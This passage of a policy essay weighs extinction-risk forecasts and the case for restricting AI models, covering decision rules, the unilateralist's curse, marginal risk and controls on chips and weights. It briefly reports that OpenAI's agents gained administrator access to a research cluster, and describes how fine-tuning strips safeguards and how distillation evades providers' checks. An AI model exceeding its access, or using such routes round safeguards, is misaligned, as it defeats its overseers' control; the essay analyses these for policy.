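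The groups also disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive, but that explains only part of the gap. When a follow-up survey had participants assume that AGI would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. Both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing extinction, though people can more easily agree to spend a little more on a neglected problem than to restrict a technology.

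The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with the outcomes of 38 shorter-term questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures, including a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than inaccurate ones. These results therefore give little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low figure or the experts' high one.

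The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed its standing panel of experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median was 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore be about how fast AI will advance, which people can check within a few years.

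### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by many of the field's best-known figures, that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures show that people with deep knowledge of AI were willing to say publicly that the danger was serious, which makes it hard to dismiss the worry as science fiction that only outsiders believe.

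The statement gave no probability or date, so someone who thought the risk was 1% over a century could sign it alongside someone who expected disaster within ten years. It also proposed no policy. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites it in support of an international body that would certify countries' AI regulation. Member countries could refuse imports from uncertified countries and limit exports of AI chips to them. A signatory who only wanted more safety research has not endorsed these measures.

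A list of signatures also leaves out the people who disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who considers it effectively zero. The study found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Someone who is good at building AI is not necessarily a good judge of whether people will lose control of it.

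More testimony followed in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his AI work, also thought 10% was not unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it."

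People inside the companies may know about systems that outsiders have not seen, so their alarm deserves some weight. Their percentages deserve less, because by now people may be giving the 10% figure partly out of habit. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models were given the AI Impacts question, and that their median answer was 10%, with far less variation than among human experts. The models learned from human writing, so their agreement probably reflects people's opinions and adds no independent evidence.

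### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise but object to using the forecasts to limit people's freedom, because a government owes those people a justification that they could reasonably be expected to accept. One of their examples is a ban on releasing open models, where those who stand to lose are entitled to ask how the probability was estimated.

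The probability of most risks can be estimated from how often they have happened before. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these can be used to estimate how likely humans are to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it.

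A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never observed a very large asteroid hitting the Earth, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and politics, and there is no comparable theory of either. Carlsmith's argument relies on judgement, not such a theory, for each of the six probabilities it multiplies.

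The remaining option is to trust people who have forecast well in the past, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this fails for rare events. Two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives an answer below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. The two would score almost identically on ordinary questions. With one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing that the first was better.

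They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

Their argument against treating the probability estimates as measurements is convincing, and the tournament results strengthen it, because accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to views on extinction risk. The same results weaken their advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts if one has to trust somebody.

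That does not clearly mean governments should ignore the probability estimates. States have often acted on dangers without a reference class of past events. During the Cold War, governments spent heavily on preventing a nuclear war between nuclear powers, although none had ever occurred and they had no reliable estimate of its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that everyone understood what the weapons did and how a war might start, which justifies action better than a percentage does.

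A government that does nothing also makes a judgment about how probable the harm is. If a restriction would work and its drawbacks are known, rejecting it means treating the risk as too small to justify them, even if nobody states a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend doing nothing, but they do tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think these would probably make extinction more likely. A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty about the risk applies to this claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

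Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus defends the use of probabilities in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that they make it possible to see who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they work well alongside other tools such as scenario planning. The ability to check forecasters' accuracy is a good reason to keep asking for numbers about the next few years, but it doesn't help much with extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to check the forecasts.

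### One law under three decision rules

Suppose a government is considering a law that would limit the spread of powerful models and cut the annual risk of extinction by a tenth. The world has about 8.2 billion people. If the annual risk without the law is $p$, the expected number of lives saved each year is

$$8.2\times10^{9}\times p\times 0.1$$

| Annual risk without the law | Expected lives saved per year |
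|---|---|
| 0.1% | 820,000 |
| 0.039% (tournament experts) | 320,000 |
| 0.005% (superforecasters) | 40,000 |
| One in ten million | 82 |

The two middle rows spread the tournament's median forecasts for 2100 evenly over the years from 2022. The law's effect on the risk is the same in every row, but the result still varies ten-thousandfold.

Comparing options by **expected value** means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the best total. Suppose the law would also slow medical research and so cause 10,000 deaths a year (an invented figure). The law would then be worth passing if the annual risk were above one in 82,000. Experts and superforecasters both put the risk higher than that, so both would pass the law despite their disagreement. If the law caused 100,000 deaths a year, the threshold would be one in 8,200, which falls between the two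 groups' estimates, so they would reach opposite decisions.

A government could average the estimates, but the highest one would largely determine the result. If officials gave the 0.1% figure only a 1% chance of being right, and a 99% chance that the risk was one in ten million, the law would save about 8,300 expected lives a year, almost all of them because of the estimate they think is probably wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The problem gets worse if the sum includes everyone who might ever be born, since almost any probability then justifies almost any sacrifice. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, also warns that an average can mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude. An expected-value calculation still needs the average, but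 his warning is a reason to look at the whole range before trusting the total.

**Precaution** means acting before there is proof of a harm, if that harm would be grave and irreversible. Under this rule the government would pass the law even if the risk were far below 0.1%, as long as extinction was a credible possibility. But restriction could also lead to irreversible harm, by helping one state gain permanent power over the others or by frightening a rival into attacking. If any credible route to catastrophe is enough to rule out a choice, precaution rules out both passing the law and rejecting it.

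Precaution is a clearer guide if the government asks which mistake it could undo. It can later allow the release of a model it has held back, but it can't recall published weights. This is a good argument for delaying publication and a weaker one for a permanent licensing system, because officials may be reluctant to give up the power once they have it.

**Robustness** means choosing a policy that does tolerably well under every reasonable view of the facts. One of the facts in dispute is whether the law would reduce the risk at all. With the invented cost of 10,000 lives included, three possibilities are:

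| Assumption | Net expected lives saved per year |
|---|---|
| Risk is 0.1%, and the law cuts it by a tenth | 810,000 |
| Risk is one in ten million, and the law cuts it by a tenth | −9,918 |
| Risk is 0.1%, and the law raises it by a tenth | −830,000 |

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The law fails that test because of the second row of the table. Protecting a developer's weights from theft might pass, since it would also stop ordinary industrial spies. But under this test, the lowest estimate of the risk is enough to rule out any expensive policy. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways also asked whether policies should be helpful if the risk is high.

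Another version of robustness is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the alternative. On the first two rows alone, passing the law could lead to 9,918 more expected deaths a year than rejecting it, while rejecting it could lead to 810,000 more than passing it, so by this rule the government should pass it. If officials also take the third row seriously, passing the law could lead to 830,000 more expected deaths a year, and they should reject it.

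All three rules therefore depend on whether restriction lowers or raises the risk, and a survey about the total risk from AI can't settle that. Another reader of the essay made a similar point by returning to asteroids. The risk an asteroid poses if nobody intervenes is easy to define. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway, and policymakers need to know what a particular measure would add to those efforts.

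### Could misuse carry the case alone?

The risk of misuse is easier to estimate than the risk of extinction because evidence can appear before a catastrophe. Researchers can count past attacks and test separate steps of an attack (as in the laboratory trial with novices), and many forecasts can be checked within a few years. For example, cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. However, a rise in fraud is weak evidence about the likelihood of mass killing.

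Experts and superforecasters also agree more closely about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the general public 35%. These forecasts include accidents as well as misuse. Participants most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and thought deliberate weaponisation less likely.

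*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which bears more directly on misuse, reports the views of 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds. The experts judged that weapons and cyberattacks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe could be either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

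According to Portfolio, roughly 70% of the AI researchers in the December 2024 survey thought that dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. A case for restricting models because of misuse would therefore start with more support.

It would also justify less. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, so a law that cut the risk by a tenth would save 1,000 lives, far fewer than the 10,000 lost under the imaginary law. Narrower measures, such as securing weights and vetting the people who want help with dangerous virology, could do better. If they halved the risk, they would save 5,000 expected lives a year, probably with much less harm.

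With numbers like these, the risk of misuse alone can justify targeted restrictions, even if the odds of extinction remain unsettled. It could justify stopping frontier development only if such attacks were much more likely or much deadlier than in the example. The 1% is also a guess, but foiled plots, new laboratory trials and attacks on real networks could show within a few years whether it is too high or too low.

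## Why more holders could mean more danger

Limiting access to a model makes people safer only if the danger grows with the number of people, companies and governments that have it. The third premise of the restriction argument is that it does, and a simple formula shows why this is plausible.

Suppose that $N$ holders act independently, and that each has the same chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that one holder causes none is $1-p$, so the chance that all $N$ of them cause none is $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

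$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each holder has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year ($p$ = 0.1%), the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% a year with ten holders and about 9.5% with a hundred. If the hundred holders keep the model for ten years, the chance over the whole period is 63%. The total risk can therefore be alarming even if every holder is fairly careful.

A holder here is anyone who can use the capability and whom nobody else can cut off. A company with its own copy of the weights is a full holder, while a customer of a hosted service is only a partial one because the provider keeps some control.

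### What the formula leaves out

Some holders are more dangerous than others. If ten companies each have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe and one group has a 5% chance, the total risk is just over 5%, nearly all of it from the one group. Adding another careful company would barely change the total. Who gets the model can therefore matter more than how many do, which is a reason to screen holders as well as count them. A developer that publishes the model's weights cannot screen who gets them.

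Restriction may also push people towards worse sources. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that if governments limit open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative, demand will move to informal and offshore suppliers that nobody monitors. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that people evade bans for convenience, but office workers using a forbidden chatbot are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

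The holders' failures may not be independent. If a hundred companies run copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, the copies might all fail together or not at all. In that extreme case, the chance of any failure stays at 0.1%, but the failure would happen in a hundred places at once. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) compare this danger to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that affected a huge number of computers because so many used similar processors. They think open models could help, since users can customise them more, which makes their behaviour more varied. Variety makes a simultaneous failure less likely, but it also makes the holders' failures more independent, which raises the chance of at least one. Holders who race each other may also raise one another's $p$, a concern raised in the Gladstone report.

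Finally, some holders are defenders, who could lower $p$, the risk per holder. If the number of holders grows from ten to a hundred, $p$ has to fall from 0.1% to about 0.01% for the total risk to stay the same. That could happen in software, where defenders can act quickly, but is harder to imagine in biology. Many defenders would also do as well with vetted access to a hosted model, though some, such as hospitals and banks that cannot send confidential data to another company, may need a model they can run themselves.

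### The unilateralist's curse

More holders can be dangerous even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, the decision falls to the most optimistic of them, who is often wrong.

Suppose that publishing a certain model would be harmful, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each developer estimates the value with a random error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single developer makes that mistake with a probability of

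$$P(\text{error}>1)\approx 16\%$$

If five developers judge independently and each has a 16% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is $1-(1-0.16)^5$, or about 58%. With twenty developers it is 97%. No developer in the example is selfish or biased towards publishing. If a law stopped two of the five, the chance would still be about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws can also recreate the problem between nations, because the government most favourable to publication may allow what the others forbid.

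By the same arithmetic, having several developers helps when publication would be good. If the true value were +1, a lone developer would wrongly hold the model back 16% of the time, but all five would do so only about 0.01% of the time. The curse therefore makes many independent decisions worrying only where a mistaken release would do more damage than a mistaken delay. This is often true of publishing weights, because it can't be undone.

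Developers could reduce the problem by sharing their evidence, holding a vote, or allowing for how their own estimate matters most when everyone else is more pessimistic. In one version of the model, four developers would get the best joint result if each published only when its own estimate was above 1 instead of 0. American microbiologists set a precedent for holding off together in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

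The unilateralist's curse can also hinder efforts to restrict powerful models. When a plan needs everyone's agreement, one participant who wrongly thinks it harmful can block it. MIRI's proposed halt would need both the United States and China, so a misjudgement by either could prevent it.

The main objection comes from history. Many people now admire Daniel Ellsberg for leaking the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought a leak would do harm. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that obeying their principle in the past might not have made the world better. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged dissent too much for other reasons. Both replies are reasonable, but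 they don't show how large the problem is in AI. Their model also leaves out developers' commercial motives. A company may publish weights to win users, or withhold them because it sells access and then call the decision caution.

### If bombs were easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban research in nuclear physics and confiscate glass and batteries, but students would soon work out the reason for the ban, and some people would hide the materials. Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened, and others would follow.

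A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. That is one reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the physics made these weapons so hard to build.

Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means at least 15% of the world's population dying, or world economic output falling by more than half and staying there for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably settle the most serious disputes between states, and people have very different motives.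 A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. In a world of 8.2 billion that would be more than 8,000 people, although most would lack the skill or opportunity to do much. How many of them would have to succeed to devastate civilization depends on the weapon. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort could make a disease that killed billions, a single group would be enough.

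A published AI model is as easy to copy as Szilard's imaginary recipe, but it can do less for its holders, at least in biology, where laboratory work is an obstacle somewhat like the need for plutonium. The novice trial suggests that models from mid-2025 did little to remove that obstacle. The hypothesis is therefore a warning about what a future model might make easy, not a reason to think that a particular existing model is dangerous.

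Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%. Halving it would make a difference only if the technology were destructive enough for thousands of users to ruin civilisation, but not so destructive that one could. The same reasoning applies to holders of a model when nobody knows $p$ to within a factor of a thousand. Reducing the number of holders from a million to ten could lower the risk a great deal, while reducing it from twenty to ten might not.

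Bostrom thinks governments would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance to protect a vulnerable world in general. His most intensive example of policing is a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to computers and, if something looks suspicious, to officials. Monitoring the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world income. States might have to build such a system before the danger appeared, because they could have only days to respond afterwards. They would need global governance because one country that refused to police its people could endanger all the others.

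He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, or that the case for these powers outweighs the case against them. A despot could use the cameras to crush opponents, and a bad world government might be impossible to replace. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* adds that surveillance could enlarge the residual by radicalising people. His example is a character from Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution. A novel is weak evidence, but a policy that creates the people it is meant to stop would clearly fail. Ćirković would rather map the possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, though a good map might also help attackers find them.

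According to a summary of *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an opposite possibility, a "Friendly World" in which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even without new powers for the state. Nielsen takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously but wants a response that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions.

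For policy on AI models, Bostrom's more modest suggestions are easier to defend. He proposes background checks in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored firms make DNA for customers so that people don't need their own machines. Hosted access to an AI model similarly lets people use it without having their own copy. He regards keeping information secret as a stopgap at best, because others will rediscover it, but a delay can still help if protective technology arrives in the meantime.

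### What one release adds

The case for or against publishing a given model depends more on how much danger the release adds than on the total danger from AI. Kapoor and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk and propose six steps for assessing it. Their group included staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which have an interest in open models, but people who want a ban can use the test just as well.

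Take a hypothetical open-weight model that is better at hacking than any published before it:

1. **Identify the threat.** "Cyberattacks" is too vague. A usable description would be that criminal gangs without expert hackers use the model to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Gangs already attack hospitals, and software for finding weaknesses has been free for years. The analyst needs to know how often attacks succeed without open models.
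3. **List the existing defences.** These include software updates, offline backups, staff who watch for intruders, and the police.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** An analyst could compare gangs' likely success with the new model against their success with the internet, older open models and hosted services. A score on a practice network shows what the model can do, but it does not show how much better a gang would do with it.
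5. **Ask how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Hospitals could use the same model to find their own weaknesses, but some have equipment they cannot update.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The answer may change if the model becomes cheaper to run or if somebody trains it further for attacks.

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they did not by themselves show that open models had increased the danger. The group itself judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use them too. That judgement is now out of date for the most capable models, some of which can carry out long attacks on practice networks, but the test's questions are still useful.

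They reached a very different result for sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long used Photoshop to make them, but open image models made it much easier and could learn to depict a particular person, and several people had already been harmed. Even so, the researchers thought that stopping the spread of models that can run on a laptop or a phone was generally infeasible. They recommended acting against versions tailored for this purpose and against distribution of the images. Limiting access to the underlying model may therefore not be the best response, even when the marginal risk is high.

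The risk estimated in the fourth step can depend heavily on the comparison used. An open model may add a lot of risk compared with an equally capable closed model that is well monitored, but almost none compared with similar open models that anyone can already download. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and argues that the United States should build safer ones of its own instead of banning them. This could lead many ordinary users to safer products and give American researchers safety improvements to share with China. It would do little to stop a determined attacker, who could still download a less safe model.

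Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk by a further 10%, it would end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start, even though no single release looked decisive. Governments would therefore need to compare each model with those available at a fixed earlier date, as well as with its latest rival.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative, so a low marginal risk of misuse does not indicate how likely loss of control is.

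### Safeguards that users can remove

A developer might lower the marginal risk by building safeguards that keep working after a model is published, but so far this has worked poorly. Gomes reports that in 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute found a little further training could still quickly remove a model's safeguards. Closed models can have the same weakness, because some companies let customers retrain them, but those companies can at least inspect a customer's training data and withdraw the service.

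Removing safeguards is also common. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that people had modified numerous open models to disable their safeguards or perform harmful tasks, and judged the technical defences "immature". A model without safeguards is not necessarily dangerous, since it may have no dangerous abilities.

The most promising defence is to keep a model from learning dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered such material out of the data used for initial training. The resulting models were more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models protected by the best methods applied after training. An attacker has to add the dangerous knowledge to a filtered model rather than recover it, and good data for this may be hard to find. *Deep Ignorance* still describes the risk from open models as fundamentally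 hard to manage, because it depends partly on the resources and aims of outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that filtering may remove useful abilities too.

Claims of tamper resistance are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that reproducible and realistic tests are lacking because researchers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. To provide a common standard, it tests 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds unsolved problems at every stage, from choosing training data to monitoring released models.

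Developers can release a model to progressively larger groups, starting with auditors, which may reveal a problem while there is still time to stop the release. Websites can remove versions that people have modified to do harm, but this makes them harder to find without deleting existing copies. If a model has a seriously dangerous ability, its developer should therefore assume that skilled users will eventually get past safeguards added after training.

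### Which dangers grow with the number of holders

The premise that more holders mean more danger is strongest for misuse, especially when users can remove a model's safeguards. It is stronger for biological attacks than for cyberattacks, where defenders gain more from wider access. In either case, it holds only if the model gives its holders something they could not already get from other models.

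The risk of losing control may depend much less on the number of holders than on what the leading developer does. Suppose a leading company has a 5% chance of losing control of its next system, and ten followers have a 0.1% chance each. The chance that at least one of them loses control is about 5.9%, so keeping the technology from all ten followers would lower the risk by less than one percentage point. The July 2026 intrusion, for example, began inside a single company.

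An older example is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which American scientists expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Secrecy and limited access did nothing to correct the mistake. Outside access to AI models might even reduce this kind of risk, because some research into how they work and fail requires the weights. But Bostrom notes that a cautious leader helps little if less careful developers soon follow. If each of the ten followers also had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance would rise to 43%.

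More holders may mean less danger when the threat is that one holder gains unchecked power. Governments and rival companies with comparable systems can more easily resist a group that tries to use AI to dominate them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees open models as protection against top-down control that would let a government interfere with access to information. By contrast, Bostrom says that a single dominant superpower could in theory supply the global control a vulnerable world needs. His argument does not require that power to be legitimate, which is a good reason to treat the argument as incomplete.

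With invented figures, suppose each holder adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of catastrophic misuse, while the risk that one holder dominates the rest is 10% divided by the number of holders:

| Holders | Misuse | Domination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |

Ten holders is the safest number in the table only because of the figures chosen, and having ten would help only if they were independent enough to restrain one another. But someone who accepted the table could consistently support cutting the number of holders from a hundred to ten while opposing a further cut to one.

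## Whether governments can slow the spread

A government that wants ten holders of a dangerous capability instead of a hundred has to control how new holders get it. The fourth premise of the argument for restriction is that governments can do this for long enough to matter. No government can block every route, so whether the premise holds depends on how much time a restriction gains and what people do with that time.

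### What a state can block

A government can ban companies on its territory from publishing a model's weights, but it has to act before the files go online. It has little power over foreign developers, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

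Governments might slow the spread of the largest models by controlling access to the hardware that runs them. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people would have to rent chips to run the model, and a state can regulate the companies that rent them out. Regulating these companies would not stop people from running smaller models because, as Gomes notes, free tools such as Ollama let people run compressed versions at home.

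A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose them to a hacker or an employee. Governments can demand better security and help provide it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a RAND scale with five levels of protection. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but stopping a state would take the fourth or fifth. Belfield judged in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third. That judgement is now old, but in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, so at least one leading company still had serious gaps. A spy agency that steals weights has little reason to share them, so a theft may add only one holder, whereas a public leak could add thousands.

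Distillation requires only a very large number of answers from a hosted model, so a copier doesn't need to break in or obtain the weights. The provider can check who its customers are, limit their requests and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful training material. A government can require such checks and punish the copying. But a copier can spread the requests over many accounts that each look ordinary, or use answers that other people have posted online. Gomes lists watermarks and fingerprints among the countermeasures, though these are better at proving afterwards that someone copied a model than at preventing the copying.

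A copied model may also be weak wherever the original refuses to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind at hacking. This is speculative, but it would make sense if Kimi K3's developer had used public versions of American models, which refuse to write attacks. In that case, safeguards against misuse would also slow the copying of dangerous skills.

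A developer can also train its own model instead of copying one, but it needs data, methods and computing power. Data and methods are almost impossible to control, so governments concentrate on chips. Smugglers still get some chips through. According to Gomes, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

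At about $31,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, that is roughly 5,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took $5.8\times10^{24}$ operations to train. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If one developer had all the smuggled chips and used 40% of their top speed, the training would take

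$$\frac{5.8\times10^{24}}{5{,}000\times10^{15}\times0.4}\approx2.9\times10^{6}\text{ seconds}\approx34\text{ days}$$

Training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took about $6.6\times10^{25}$ operations, by an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. The same chips would need just over a year to perform that many. A modest leak of chips is therefore enough to reproduce a capability that others already have, but it is much less useful to a developer trying to take the lead.

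A developer can also rent chips in another country instead of importing them. Governments can make cloud companies identify their customers and report large jobs, but a customer can hide behind a shell company or divide the job among several providers. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor would send a puzzle to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to return a solution in time might be in use for unreported training, and the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. Gomes cites a count of only 30 countries whose public cloud services offer suitable chips, so such a system would not need every government's cooperation.

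### Fissile material and encryption software

A frontier model needs advanced chips much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both the chips and the fissile material come from large, expensive plants. Chips may be the easier of the two to control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps a list of civilian products that can also help a weapons programme. Belfield notes that each product on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three.

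The comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker for the models themselves. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade, which gives inspectors a clear line between civilian and military use. AI has no such line, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Intelligence agencies can notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border, but a model can be sent abroad as a file. There are also more organisations to watch. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two.

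Nuclear controls have failed at times too. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* notes that President Truman and many of his aides expected the Soviet Union to need decades to build an atomic bomb. It tested one in 1949. China later built its own despite export controls. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons after eighty years, so a system of controls can fail several times and still keep the number of holders small.

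Controlling a model's weights after release is like controlling encryption software. For about thirty years after the Second World War, a few governments had a near-monopoly on advanced codes, partly because the machines were expensive. Academic researchers published a new method, RSA, in the late 1970s, and by the early 1990s home computers were fast enough to use it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad although American law treated strong encryption as a munition. By 2000 the US government had largely abandoned its controls. They failed once the method was public and ordinary people owned machines that could run it. Small AI models have already reached that point, while the largest still need hardware that few people own.

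Governments' loss of control over encryption did little lasting damage, because encryption mostly protects its users. That gives no reason to expect as little damage from the spread of software that helps people make a pathogen.

### Cheaper training

The cost of reaching a given capability falls over time as chips get cheaper and developers find better training methods. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). More people can afford to train a model with that capability (the access effect), and those who already have large budgets can train better models for the same money (the performance effect). A capability can therefore spread widely while the leaders remain just as far ahead.

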